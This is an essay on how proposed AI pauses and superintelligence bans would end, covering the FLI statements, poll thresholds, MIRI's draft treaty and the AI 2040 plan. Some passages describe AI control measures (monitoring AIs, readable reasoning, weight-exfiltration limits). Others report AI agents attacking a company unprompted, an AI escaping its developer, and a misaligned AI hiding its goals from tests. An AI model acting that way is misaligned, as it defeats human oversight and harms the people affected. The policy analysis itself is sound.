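The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". If the labs did not act quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. It also said that powerful AI should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks "will be manageable".

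The six months were a minimum, so they did not work as a sunset clause. If every lab had stopped at once, the earliest date for resuming would have been 22 September 2023, but there was no latest date. The labs and independent experts were to spend the pause writing safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts auditing the work. The signatories did not name anyone to decide whether that standard had been met, a decision that a judge or jury makes in a criminal trial.

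Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, that the new regulators and safeguards would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. They hoped that companies would at least use the time to coordinate. No leading lab announced a pause. When the six months ended, FLI published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which signatories discussed what should happen next.

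On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the employees weren't asking for a pause. Their request still raises the same questions about evidence and authority for starting a slowdown as other proposals raise for ending one, since somebody would have to decide when slowing down had become necessary.

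Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the statement and then, in September, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that the time had come. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue under his proposal. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make AI systems behave as intended.

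That year or two is how much later critical capability would arrive, not how long companies would have to slow down. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, pacing would work by delaying it until 2029 or 2030, but companies would have to hold back for the whole period until then. The embedded evaluators could check whether a company kept its promises, which is more than most of these plans offer. But nobody could confirm the delay afterwards, because nobody would know when the capability would have arrived without pacing.

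Amodei also thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense". The models of the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument against pausing to do research, but a weaker one against the letter's other proposals, because governments could have started building regulators and a system for tracking chips without better models to study.

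In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that only Anthropic can judge. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed about the time needed. His reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and that the United States should pause research as soon as possible while it sought a deal. Because the two differ over how hard the safety problem is, neither could persuade the other by naming a better date, which is a reason to tie the end of a pause to a condition instead.

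### Conditions for reopening

PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a treaty that would pause training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Under its proposal, an international agency modelled on the IAEA would approve large training runs. Engineers could try to show that a system is safe with a safety case, but a technical agency would be badly placed to judge whether it is under democratic control, since that concerns who governs the technology. If the agency approved runs one at a time, the pause might also end gradually, without governments ever deciding to end it.

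In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), FLI's executive director, proposes closing what he calls the gates to AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He would set hard caps on computation, enforced by law and by security features built into AI chips. One cap would limit training, to keep systems from becoming too powerful. Another would limit operation, because a developer could otherwise run a model of permitted size fast enough to outpace the people overseeing it. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as people control it.

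He would reopen the gates only after people have developed "the scientific understanding and governance capacity" to do so safely, and he wants "humanity as a whole" to decide. He includes governance because he thinks many of the dangers, such as concentrated power, would remain even if AI systems did exactly what people wanted. Including governance makes the condition broader than a safety test and harder to check.

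*Keep the Future Human* is more exact in its ninth chapter, "Engineering the future". There Aguirre says that people can wait until they can build AGI in a "guaranteed safe and beneficial way", and he defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he calls doing the same for advanced AI very ambitious. He gives this definition for tools inside the gates, so applying it to the decision to reopen them is an inference, though a natural one.

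Seven months later his Future of Life Institute published the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and there must also be "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the release on 22 October. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

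The statement is stricter than Aguirre's essay in one respect. Aguirre imagines that people might eventually choose "more sovereign systems that are less like tools", which they would presumably not fully control. A benevolent AI that nobody could switch off might therefore be acceptable under the essay, but it would not meet the statement's requirement of control.

Under the wording "not lifted before", governments couldn't lift the ban until both conditions held, but they wouldn't have to lift it then. Signatories disagree about whether they signed a call for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the launch announcement, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell says this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. By his account, a developer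 with adequate safeguards could go ahead, and he doesn't mention public buy-in. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban.

Both texts count as sketched under the grading rule.

| Question | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sketched: at least six months, and confidence about effects and risks | Sketched: scientific consensus and public buy-in |
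| Evidence | Sketched: protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Sketched: scientific and public opinion, with no measure of either |
| Verifier | Sketched: independent experts audit the protocols | Undefined |
| Decider | Undefined: "we" | Undefined |
| What follows | Sketched: training resumes under shared protocols and new regulators | Undefined |
| Default | Undefined: no latest date | Sketched: the ban stays until both conditions hold, with no rule after that |

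### What would count as scientific consensus

Governments could copy the statement's two conditions into a treaty and ask a secretariat to report when they had been met. To test for consensus, the secretariat would need a list of scientists, a question to ask them, and a threshold for broad agreement.

The choice of whom to poll could decide the result by itself. Suppose the secretariat polls 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 80% think superintelligence will be built safely, and 500 AI safety specialists, of whom only 30% do. Then 8,150 of the 10,500 respondents, or about 78%, think it will be safe. That would be enough to end the ban if the threshold were 75%, but not if it were 80%. If the specialists also had to reach the threshold as a separate group, their 30% would fall far short of either. Someone would also have to decide whether to include researchers at the AI companies, who know the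 most about unreleased models but often own shares in the firms that want to sell them.

The result would also depend on how the question was worded and what level of risk counted as safe. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing outcomes as bad as human extinction. If the treaty had counted a risk below 10% as safe and a simple majority as consensus, 62% would have judged AI safe under one wording, but only 49% under another. Few people who signed the statement would call a 10% chance of extinction safe. With a limit of one in a million, the example Brundage uses, the researchers would almost certainly have rejected the claim of safety under any wording. Only about one in seven of the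 people invited replied, so the secretariat would also need a rule for how to treat people who don't respond.

The signatories also chose the words "will be done safely", which set a stricter condition than "can be done safely". Scientists can judge whether a method works, but whether a developer will use it properly depends on the developer, its deadlines and its rivals. A researcher could reasonably believe that a careful laboratory would succeed and still conclude that the work will not be done safely, because the laboratories most likely to try would skip precautions.

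### What would count as public buy-in

FLI published a poll alongside the statement, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and classed 64% as not "bought in" to superhuman AI, 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in". The first group combines 30% who think nobody should ever develop it with 34% who would allow it only after someone confirmed that people could control it and make it safe.

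That 34% makes the poll hard to use as a test. The statement also requires a scientific consensus on safety, so by the time anyone measured buy-in, these people might consider their own condition met. The same answers then give very different totals:

| Who counts as bought in | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| People who would develop it through normal business or as fast as possible | 16% |
| Those people, plus everyone who would accept it once confirmed safe | 50% |
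| Both groups, plus the ambiguous | 66% |

The last figure would easily meet a simple majority rule but would miss a two-thirds rule by less than a percentage point, a gap well within the poll's 2.2-point margin of error. However, some of the 34% may not believe the scientists when the time comes.

FLI's own summaries word the poll results differently. Its launch announcement, which Hardin reproduces, describes the 64% as holding that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is "scientific agreement" that it is safe, although almost half of them had said it should never be developed. In the same announcement, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who want it as quickly as possible, so his figure would include the roughly 11% who would leave it to normal business.

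Other pollsters asked different questions and got different results. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in one 2023 survey 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast and 30% thought its pace was fine, while in another poll 72% preferred slowing it down. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, within days of FLI's poll, and found "mixed views" on AI's risks and benefits. A government could therefore choose a poll question to support its claim that public buy-in was present or absent.

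The secretariat might try to poll only people who understand the subject. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do, and 13% of the high scorers were bought in, compared with 23% of the low scorers. But the quiz treated the belief that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down as correct, so a high score may partly reflect worry. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were much more supportive, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. Among people working in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

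A prohibition on superintelligence would also apply outside the United States. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83% of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. If a treaty required buy-in from the world's population, India and China would make up more than a third of the sample. If it required a majority in every member country, one sceptical country could keep the ban in place everywhere. The drafters would also have to decide whether one favourable poll was enough or whether support had to last, for example, five years.

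### Leaving the clause to negotiators

The case for leaving the statement vague is that a petition doesn't need voting rules. Its organizers wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the 2023 letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame, and says the newer statement's strength is the breadth of its coalition. Bannon and Rice could agree that a ban needs scientific and public consent before it ends, but they probably would not have agreed on requiring approval from 75% of a list of researchers. Any number chosen in 2025 might also look foolish by the time a treaty was ready, and the 2023 letter had already shown that a precise demand can become outdated when its date passes.

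This is a good defence of the statement as a way to gather support, but it works less well if people treat the two conditions as a plan for ending the ban. A government eager to build superintelligence could say that 62% of researchers and 66% of the public is enough, while one that wanted a permanent ban could ask for near unanimity, and both could claim to be following the text. The signatories also can't count on negotiators to set these thresholds. MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty for a halt of this kind with unlimited duration.

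FLI could have narrowed the gap by naming who would judge, without choosing any percentages. In its own poll, Americans asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI put international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations ahead of the companies building it. Half a sentence giving the decision to such a body would have prevented each government from setting its own thresholds, while still leaving them to be set later. The addition might have lost FLI some signatures, since one in five of the people Bryson Gillette surveyed said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

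## MIRI's draft agreement of unlimited duration

Governments that wanted to turn the Statement on Superintelligence into a treaty could start from a complete draft that Scher and colleagues at MIRI released on 18 November 2025, with a long commentary. The commentary describes a halt that ends when building advanced AI is no longer too dangerous, but the articles, which governments would sign, contain no such end condition.

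### What governments would agree to

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. They would also ban every training run above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical body and use only methods on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing.

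By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Some developers had published the weights, so governments couldn't recall those models. Under the draft agreement, people could keep using the old models but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Members would also move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could easily exceed the lower threshold but would find it impractical to exceed the upper one.

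To keep better algorithms from undermining these limits, the technical body would also divide sensitive research into work that members must monitor and work they must ban. Sensitive research includes methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, ways to train AI across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

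### Four conditions that appear in no article

Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until the conditions around AI development are "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest that governments might require the following before lifting the restrictions: an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence are effective, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. Leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. They say the details are open to debate.

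"Years-long" could mean three years or thirty. The draft agreement calls for consensus only on whether methods work, which would be easier to test than the consensus in the Statement on Superintelligence, though somebody would still have to decide whom to poll.

The ban would make some of this evidence hard to get, because alignment researchers could build a track record only on the old models and on new ones below 10^24 operations. Some of their work might count as restricted, since a better way to train a model to do what people want can also make it more capable. A monitored development project would eventually need to train models larger than the ban allows. The draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body exempt particular activities, including safety evaluations, even above 10^24 operations.

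Article XV begins, "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration." None of the four conditions appears there or in any of the other fourteen articles. The closest is in the preamble, where governments affirm the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". This phrase implies that conditions might change, and a lawyer could cite it when arguing about the agreement's purpose, but it doesn't oblige anyone to check whether they have changed. When Scher and colleagues published the report in conference proceedings in July 2026, the abstract still described a halt that would last until AI development "can proceed without these risks".

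The draft's precedent for unlimited duration is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which uses almost the same words. An unlimited term suits that treaty because its parties never planned to resume making nerve gas, even if chemists learned to handle it safely. The ban remained just as useful after the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, since any country could make more. MIRI's ban, by contrast, is meant to buy time for research that would let people build what it prohibits. The NPT, which scheduled a decision on its duration after 25 years, is arguably a closer model for an arrangement its parties might not want forever.

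### Lifting the ban, step by step

If the agreement took effect at the start of 2028, the coalition's Executive Council would call review conferences, open to every member, in 2031, 2034, 2037 and 2040. Under Article XIV, the delegates would assess whether the agreement was achieving its purposes, but they couldn't change or end it, even if most alignment researchers were convinced by 2040 that they could build a safe superintelligence. The ban could pass that review whether or not it was still needed.

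The draft also doesn't require anyone to report to the delegates on alignment. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds need revising, but those tests mainly measure the models' capabilities. The body starts with seven divisions, covering matters such as chip tracking, research controls and finance, and none is responsible for judging progress on alignment.

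A member that wanted to lift the ban could send a recommendation to the Executive Council, which would have to consider it but could reject it. If the Council supported the recommendation, it would send a proposed amendment to all members with an explanation, and the amendment would take effect once every Council member agreed. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block the change. The other members, which might number more than 180, would have no vote, and an amendment would apply to them even if they objected.

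Raising the training limit would not make it legal to build superintelligence, because Article I bans it outright. Even a safe superintelligence would presumably meet the draft's definition, since it would still be able to destroy humanity. Building one would therefore remain illegal until the Council amended Article I or the definition. The Council would probably have to relax the research limits as well. If it changed only these provisions, the chip register, the factory inspections and the Council itself would continue, because no article deals with dissolving the coalition. Miotti and Wasil's treaty, like MIRI's draft, has a separate ban, in its case on AGI, that would remain if its compute threshold were lifted.

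### What the technical body could loosen

Article IV lets the technical body change the training thresholds without an amendment to the agreement. Under the procedure in Article III, the body's head, the Director-General, proposes changes, and any member of the Council can veto them. If neither government objected, the body could raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 operations.

Article III doesn't make clear whether a routine change takes effect unless someone objects, or only after the Council approves it. The difference could matter to a government that was willing to allow a looser rule but didn't want to vote for it publicly. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The article doesn't limit this power to tightening the thresholds, though a security risk would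 rarely be a reason to allow more AI training.

The Director-General can also declare an activity safe and let it exceed the training limit under supervision, again subject to a veto. The monitored project that Scher and colleagues want to see before lifting the ban could start this way, although it would have to stop short of superintelligence. However, Article XIV requires an amendment for any "fundamental" revision of an article's purpose. If the technical body raised the limit to 10^30 operations, far beyond any known training run, Article IV would forbid almost nothing. A member could reasonably argue that this needed an amendment, though the same two governments would make the final decision either way.

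They also control the technical body's leadership and money. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and adopts the budget, both by consensus. If relations between the United States and China broke down, the Council might be unable to replace a Director-General or agree on a budget. The ban would remain in force by default, but the inspectors might run out of money to enforce it.

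### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw on the same "supreme interests" grounds as under the NPT, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the member must help the coalition ensure that it can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. This means destroying all its chip clusters above the 16-H100 limit and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or moving them to a place abroad that the Council approves.

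A cluster at that limit is about the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal digest of the agreement. Scher and colleagues list all supercomputers as examples of larger clusters, so the country might have to give up machines it uses for weather forecasting and physics as well as for AI.

The terms are this strict because a country with large data centres could break out quickly. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours. If a country with that many chips left the agreement, the others would have very little time to react.

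Unlike leaving most treaties, leaving this agreement would not free a country to do what it forbids. A former member would have fewer chips than it had before, would have trouble buying more, and could still face sanctions or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that similar threats did not stop North Korea from leaving the NPT and building nuclear weapons. The draft omits tougher options that they mention, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

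The draft has no rule for two situations that could arise if one of the two leading governments, the United States or China, withdrew. The withdrawing government would apparently stay on the Council during its year of notice, where it could veto the places proposed for its own chips. After it left, the other government would be the only remaining member of the Council, unless the two had already added others, and might be able to amend the agreement alone. Either government seems very unlikely to ship its data centres abroad on these terms. It would more likely keep its chips despite the threat of attack, and the agreement would collapse.

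### When an attack must stop

Article XII allows members to take "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The draft specifies how these actions end much more carefully than how the ban ends. A state that takes one must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must then stop without delay if the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, if the chips are verified to have been surrendered or destroyed, or if the state itself decides that the threat has abated. It may not annex territory or occupy it permanently.

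A government under attack would therefore know what it had to do. Outsiders could check some of this by satellite, such as whether a data centre had been destroyed. The review that follows has a weakness, because the Executive Council decides whether an attack was justified. If that decision also requires consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The draft also includes smaller end conditions. For example, monitoring of a chip factory ends once the factory has closed or switched to other work and the technical body is satisfied with how that was done. The draft could have used the form of Article XII for the whole ban by requiring any Council member that blocks lifting the ban to publish the conditions on which it would agree.

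| Question | The ban, in the articles | The ban, in the commentary | Protective actions, in Article XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undefined: "unlimited duration" | Sketched: AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Specified: the activity ceases, the chips are gone, or the attacker sees no more threat |
| Evidence | Undefined | Sketched: four suggested conditions, with no measure for any | Sketched: outsiders can check for destroyed chips, but "ceased" has no test |
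| Verifier | Undefined: the technical body tests models, not progress on alignment | Undefined | Sketched: the coalition, or the attacker itself |
| Decider | Specified: the whole Executive Council, by amendment | Sketched: "world leaders" | Sketched: the coalition certifies, but the attacker can also decide alone |
| What follows | Undefined: no article on dissolution | Sketched: safe superintelligence, with some coordination continuing | Specified: the attack stops without delay |
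| Default | Specified: the ban continues | Sketched: the ban lasts as long as necessary | Sketched: the attack may continue |

Under the grading rule, the end of the ban counts as undefined based on the articles alone, because the review conferences cannot reopen the terms. If the commentary is included, the end of the ban counts as sketched.

### After the halt

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues imagine six stages on the way to superintelligence. The first four lead from a joint American and Chinese declaration to the agreement, with detailed steps such as confidential yearly disclosures about important AI systems. In the fifth stage, "Solving for ASI", countries focus on alignment and on problems such as misuse and concentrated power. They also jointly protect critical infrastructure and adapt the agreement as circumstances change.

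In the sixth stage, which the appendix covers in one sentence, the world puts the solutions into practice and "maintains safety and coordination mechanisms". Some of the institutions would therefore outlive the ban, but the appendix doesn't specify which ones, or who would decide that the fifth stage was complete. Scher and colleagues call the whole sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. MIRI's digest ends earlier, at the point where the agreement has gained time for research.

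Even this was an advance on the halt that MIRI described in May 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI activity worldwide. Governments would build it before agreeing whether to use it. If they did use it, they might first deal with an emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer, then pause for months or years while they worked on a moratorium that could last for decades.

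Barnett and Scher mention a single scientific project like CERN as one possibility for what would follow the halt, but "largely leave such questions to the future". They list "Not a complete strategy" among the halt's disadvantages. They want the halt to last until researchers have robust solutions to the technical problems, and they add that nobody yet knows what all those problems are. This is probably the best defense of vague conditions, since a list written today might omit the problem that matters most.

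### From fifteen seats to two

MIRI's agreement also has a more democratic forerunner, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same training limits and much of the same wording. The draft is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the institute's leaders. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

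The earlier treaty differs from the November draft mainly in who decides. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose members would meet at least once a year and have one vote each. The agency's council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. A majority of the council could approve changes to the training thresholds. With all 15 council members present, eight countries could raise the thresholds even if both the United States and China objected, which is impossible under the November draft.

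Amending the treaty itself would be harder, since every member would have to accept the change. An amendment recommended by the council would pass unless a country rejected it within 90 days, so one small state could keep the ban in place. Under the November draft, only members of the Executive Council can block an amendment. MIRI's revision therefore made the thresholds harder to loosen but reduced the number of governments that must agree to end the ban.

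The earlier draft let a developer start a run between the two thresholds if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could keep extending its review. The later draft requires both inspectors to approve such a run before it starts. Only the earlier draft's budget clause invited voluntary contributions for alignment research.

Both drafts have unlimited duration and require 12 months' notice and the surrender of chips. The annotations in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explain the lack of a plan for resuming AI development. Agreeing on how development should eventually continue would be "an extra difficult step". Governments can agree to stop the race without that step, and could negotiate it separately.

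Scher and colleagues say the smaller council reflects who holds power. The United States and China lead the field, so no agreement would work without them. The coalition can also respond faster to new technology if fewer governments have to approve changes. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might join the Council later.

### The case for an open-ended halt

Scher and colleagues think it is probably hard to align superintelligence and to be confident in any solution. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They therefore want governments to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the alignment work went well. Extending a short halt would be harder, because governments that signed up for five years and then needed twenty would have to negotiate an extension while companies were getting ready to train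 again.

MIRI also argues that even if alignment were solved quickly, governments would probably still want years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power, and that nobody knows how hard those problems are either.

People who favour a shorter pause often expect AI to do much of the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AGIs may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly. Stronger systems would have a better chance, but building them could itself go wrong. Early AGIs might also have goals of their own, so researchers would need a way to get honest work out of systems they couldn't trust. Scher and colleagues say the plan might succeed, but that relying on it would be "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

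These arguments make a good case against a fixed end date and a weaker one against a shorter, staged delay like the one in AI 2040. They don't explain why the articles omit the four conditions, since governments could include conditions without a date. The explanation given for the earlier treaty seems more relevant. The United States and China might agree to stop long before they could agree on what counts as strong control of misuse. But leaving the question out only postpones that negotiation until each country has a veto.

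Scher and colleagues accept that the halt might not last as long as it should. If leaders suspected that someone was secretly building superintelligence, they might have to choose between living with that risk and abandoning the agreement so they could build it themselves. If they abandoned the agreement, the ban would end without anyone having shown that the technology was safe.

### Two vetoes

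Articles III and XIV also create the opposite risk, that the ban never ends. Both governments would have to want it lifted at the same time. If each had an 80% chance of agreeing at a given review, and their decisions were independent, the chance that both agreed would be 64%. With five members on the Council, it would fall to about 33%. Real governments would read much of the same research, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but lifting the ban would still require persuading each new member.

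A government might also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. If it expected to fall behind once the race resumed, it would have a reason to prolong the halt. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement, so either country might be the weaker one years later. A government could also withhold its consent to win concessions on trade or Taiwan.

Something like this happened with the UN sanctions on Iraq. The Security Council imposed them in 1990 without an end date, and in 1991 it decided that the ban on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq's disarmament was disputed and any permanent member could withhold agreement, so most of the sanctions lasted until after the 2003 invasion. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991, though it had also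 obstructed inspectors for years.

Supporters of the draft could answer that two vetoes are a sensible precaution. If superintelligence might kill everyone, scientists in two rival countries should be convinced it is safe before anyone builds it, because people can recover from an unnecessary delay but not from extinction. Both governments would also forgo the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI during a delay, so pressure on a holdout would probably grow. This answer is strong if each government uses its veto to judge safety, but the draft does not require that. A delay would also deny those benefits to billions of people in countries without a vote.

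Those countries would have another reason to worry, because the votes of the United States and China are also enough to amend the agreement. The two could exempt a joint project of their own and keep the ban for everybody else. By then the other members would have put their large chip clusters under the coalition's monitoring. Scher and colleagues want a globally monitored project before the restrictions end, but Article XIV would allow the two governments to start a project without letting the rest of the world monitor it.

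## AI 2040 and its plan to delay superintelligence

MIRI's draft agreement would restrict AI development for as long as the danger lasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, expects any such deal between the United States and China to break down eventually. Its plan would allow AI to keep improving during the deal, up to roughly the level of the best human experts. People would then use those systems to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

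AI 2040: Plan A, published on 9 July 2026, presents the plan as a year-by-year story. Thomas Larsen led the project, and his five co-authors include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project. Their previous story, AI 2027, was a forecast, but the organization's announcement post, *AI 2040* (2026), calls the new one a recommendation. The authors chose to have the American government act wisely in the story, while other governments act as the authors would expect. Kokotajlo told the legal site Lawfare that writing a plan out this way often exposes problems its authors hadn't noticed. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

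### From the deal to the pause

In this story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates debate five plans. Plan D is to race. Plan C is to give up a few months of America's lead to work on safety. Plan B is to also slow China down by force, with measures ranging from strict export controls to sabotage and even missile strikes. Plan A is a verified slowdown agreed with China, and Plan S, for "shut it all down", is a much longer halt.

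The winner makes the deal with China around 2029. Kokotajlo now partly regrets that so little happens in the story before then. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote some of the scenario but isn't a listed author, explains the next steps in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready, and the system is in place by 2030.

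In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba resume training better AIs in the monitored data centres. They must stay under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising it, at about the level of top human geniuses. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research, which omits the large rise in capability between the early and mid-2030s.

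In Plan A, AIs cure diseases and the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which governments cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, but citizens receive a dividend they can live on. Voters would therefore have less reason to demand an early end to the pause than under a full halt like MIRI's.

### What each step requires

| Step | Condition |
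|---|---|
| Resume training, about 2030 | Each country can inspect nearly all of the other's AI chips |
| Raise the ceiling, early 2030s | Companies can make safety cases at the new level, and both countries raise it together |
| Stop raising it, mid-2030s | Beyond this level, people could no longer count on confining the AIs |
| Hand sovereign powers to AIs, about 2040 | People are very certain that the AIs are aligned |
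| Build superintelligence, 2040 in the story | A method of alignment exists that will also work for superintelligence |

Until the pause, Plan A relies mainly on safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that airlines and nuclear plants already use them. A developer could argue that an AI would not try to cause harm, or that it would fail if it tried. Plan A uses the second argument, known as control, because nobody would yet be able to prove the first.

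To make that argument, the companies keep the AIs in data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Guards search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Developers keep the models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned AIs, under tight security, to test how well they can hack or manipulate people. None of these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the governments pause development before reaching one.

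During the pause, the AIs work on alignment. At first people can't fully trust them, so the early research aims to get enough honest work out of them to make the next generation more trustworthy. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own. He thinks a billion aligned, human-level AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could plausibly do it in a few years. Together they would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking in a year, though their experiments would still take time to run.

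Alexander expects several halts along the way, perhaps with some training runs restarted from scratch. He worries most about a failure that nobody can see. A clever AI that knew it was misaligned might hide the fact until it no longer needed to, so good test results wouldn't prove that it was aligned. In the best case, he writes, researchers would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it was aligned, or at least that it would accept correction.

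### Who approves a step

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, with no single global regulator, but all the countries can see what the others are doing. The companies must publish how they train their models and what their research finds. AI 2040 calls this rule total research transparency. A company would therefore submit its safety case to its own country's regulator, while regulators abroad, independent risk assessors and academics could all look for mistakes in it. Kokotajlo argues that this guards against a regulator that is short of experts or too close to the companies.

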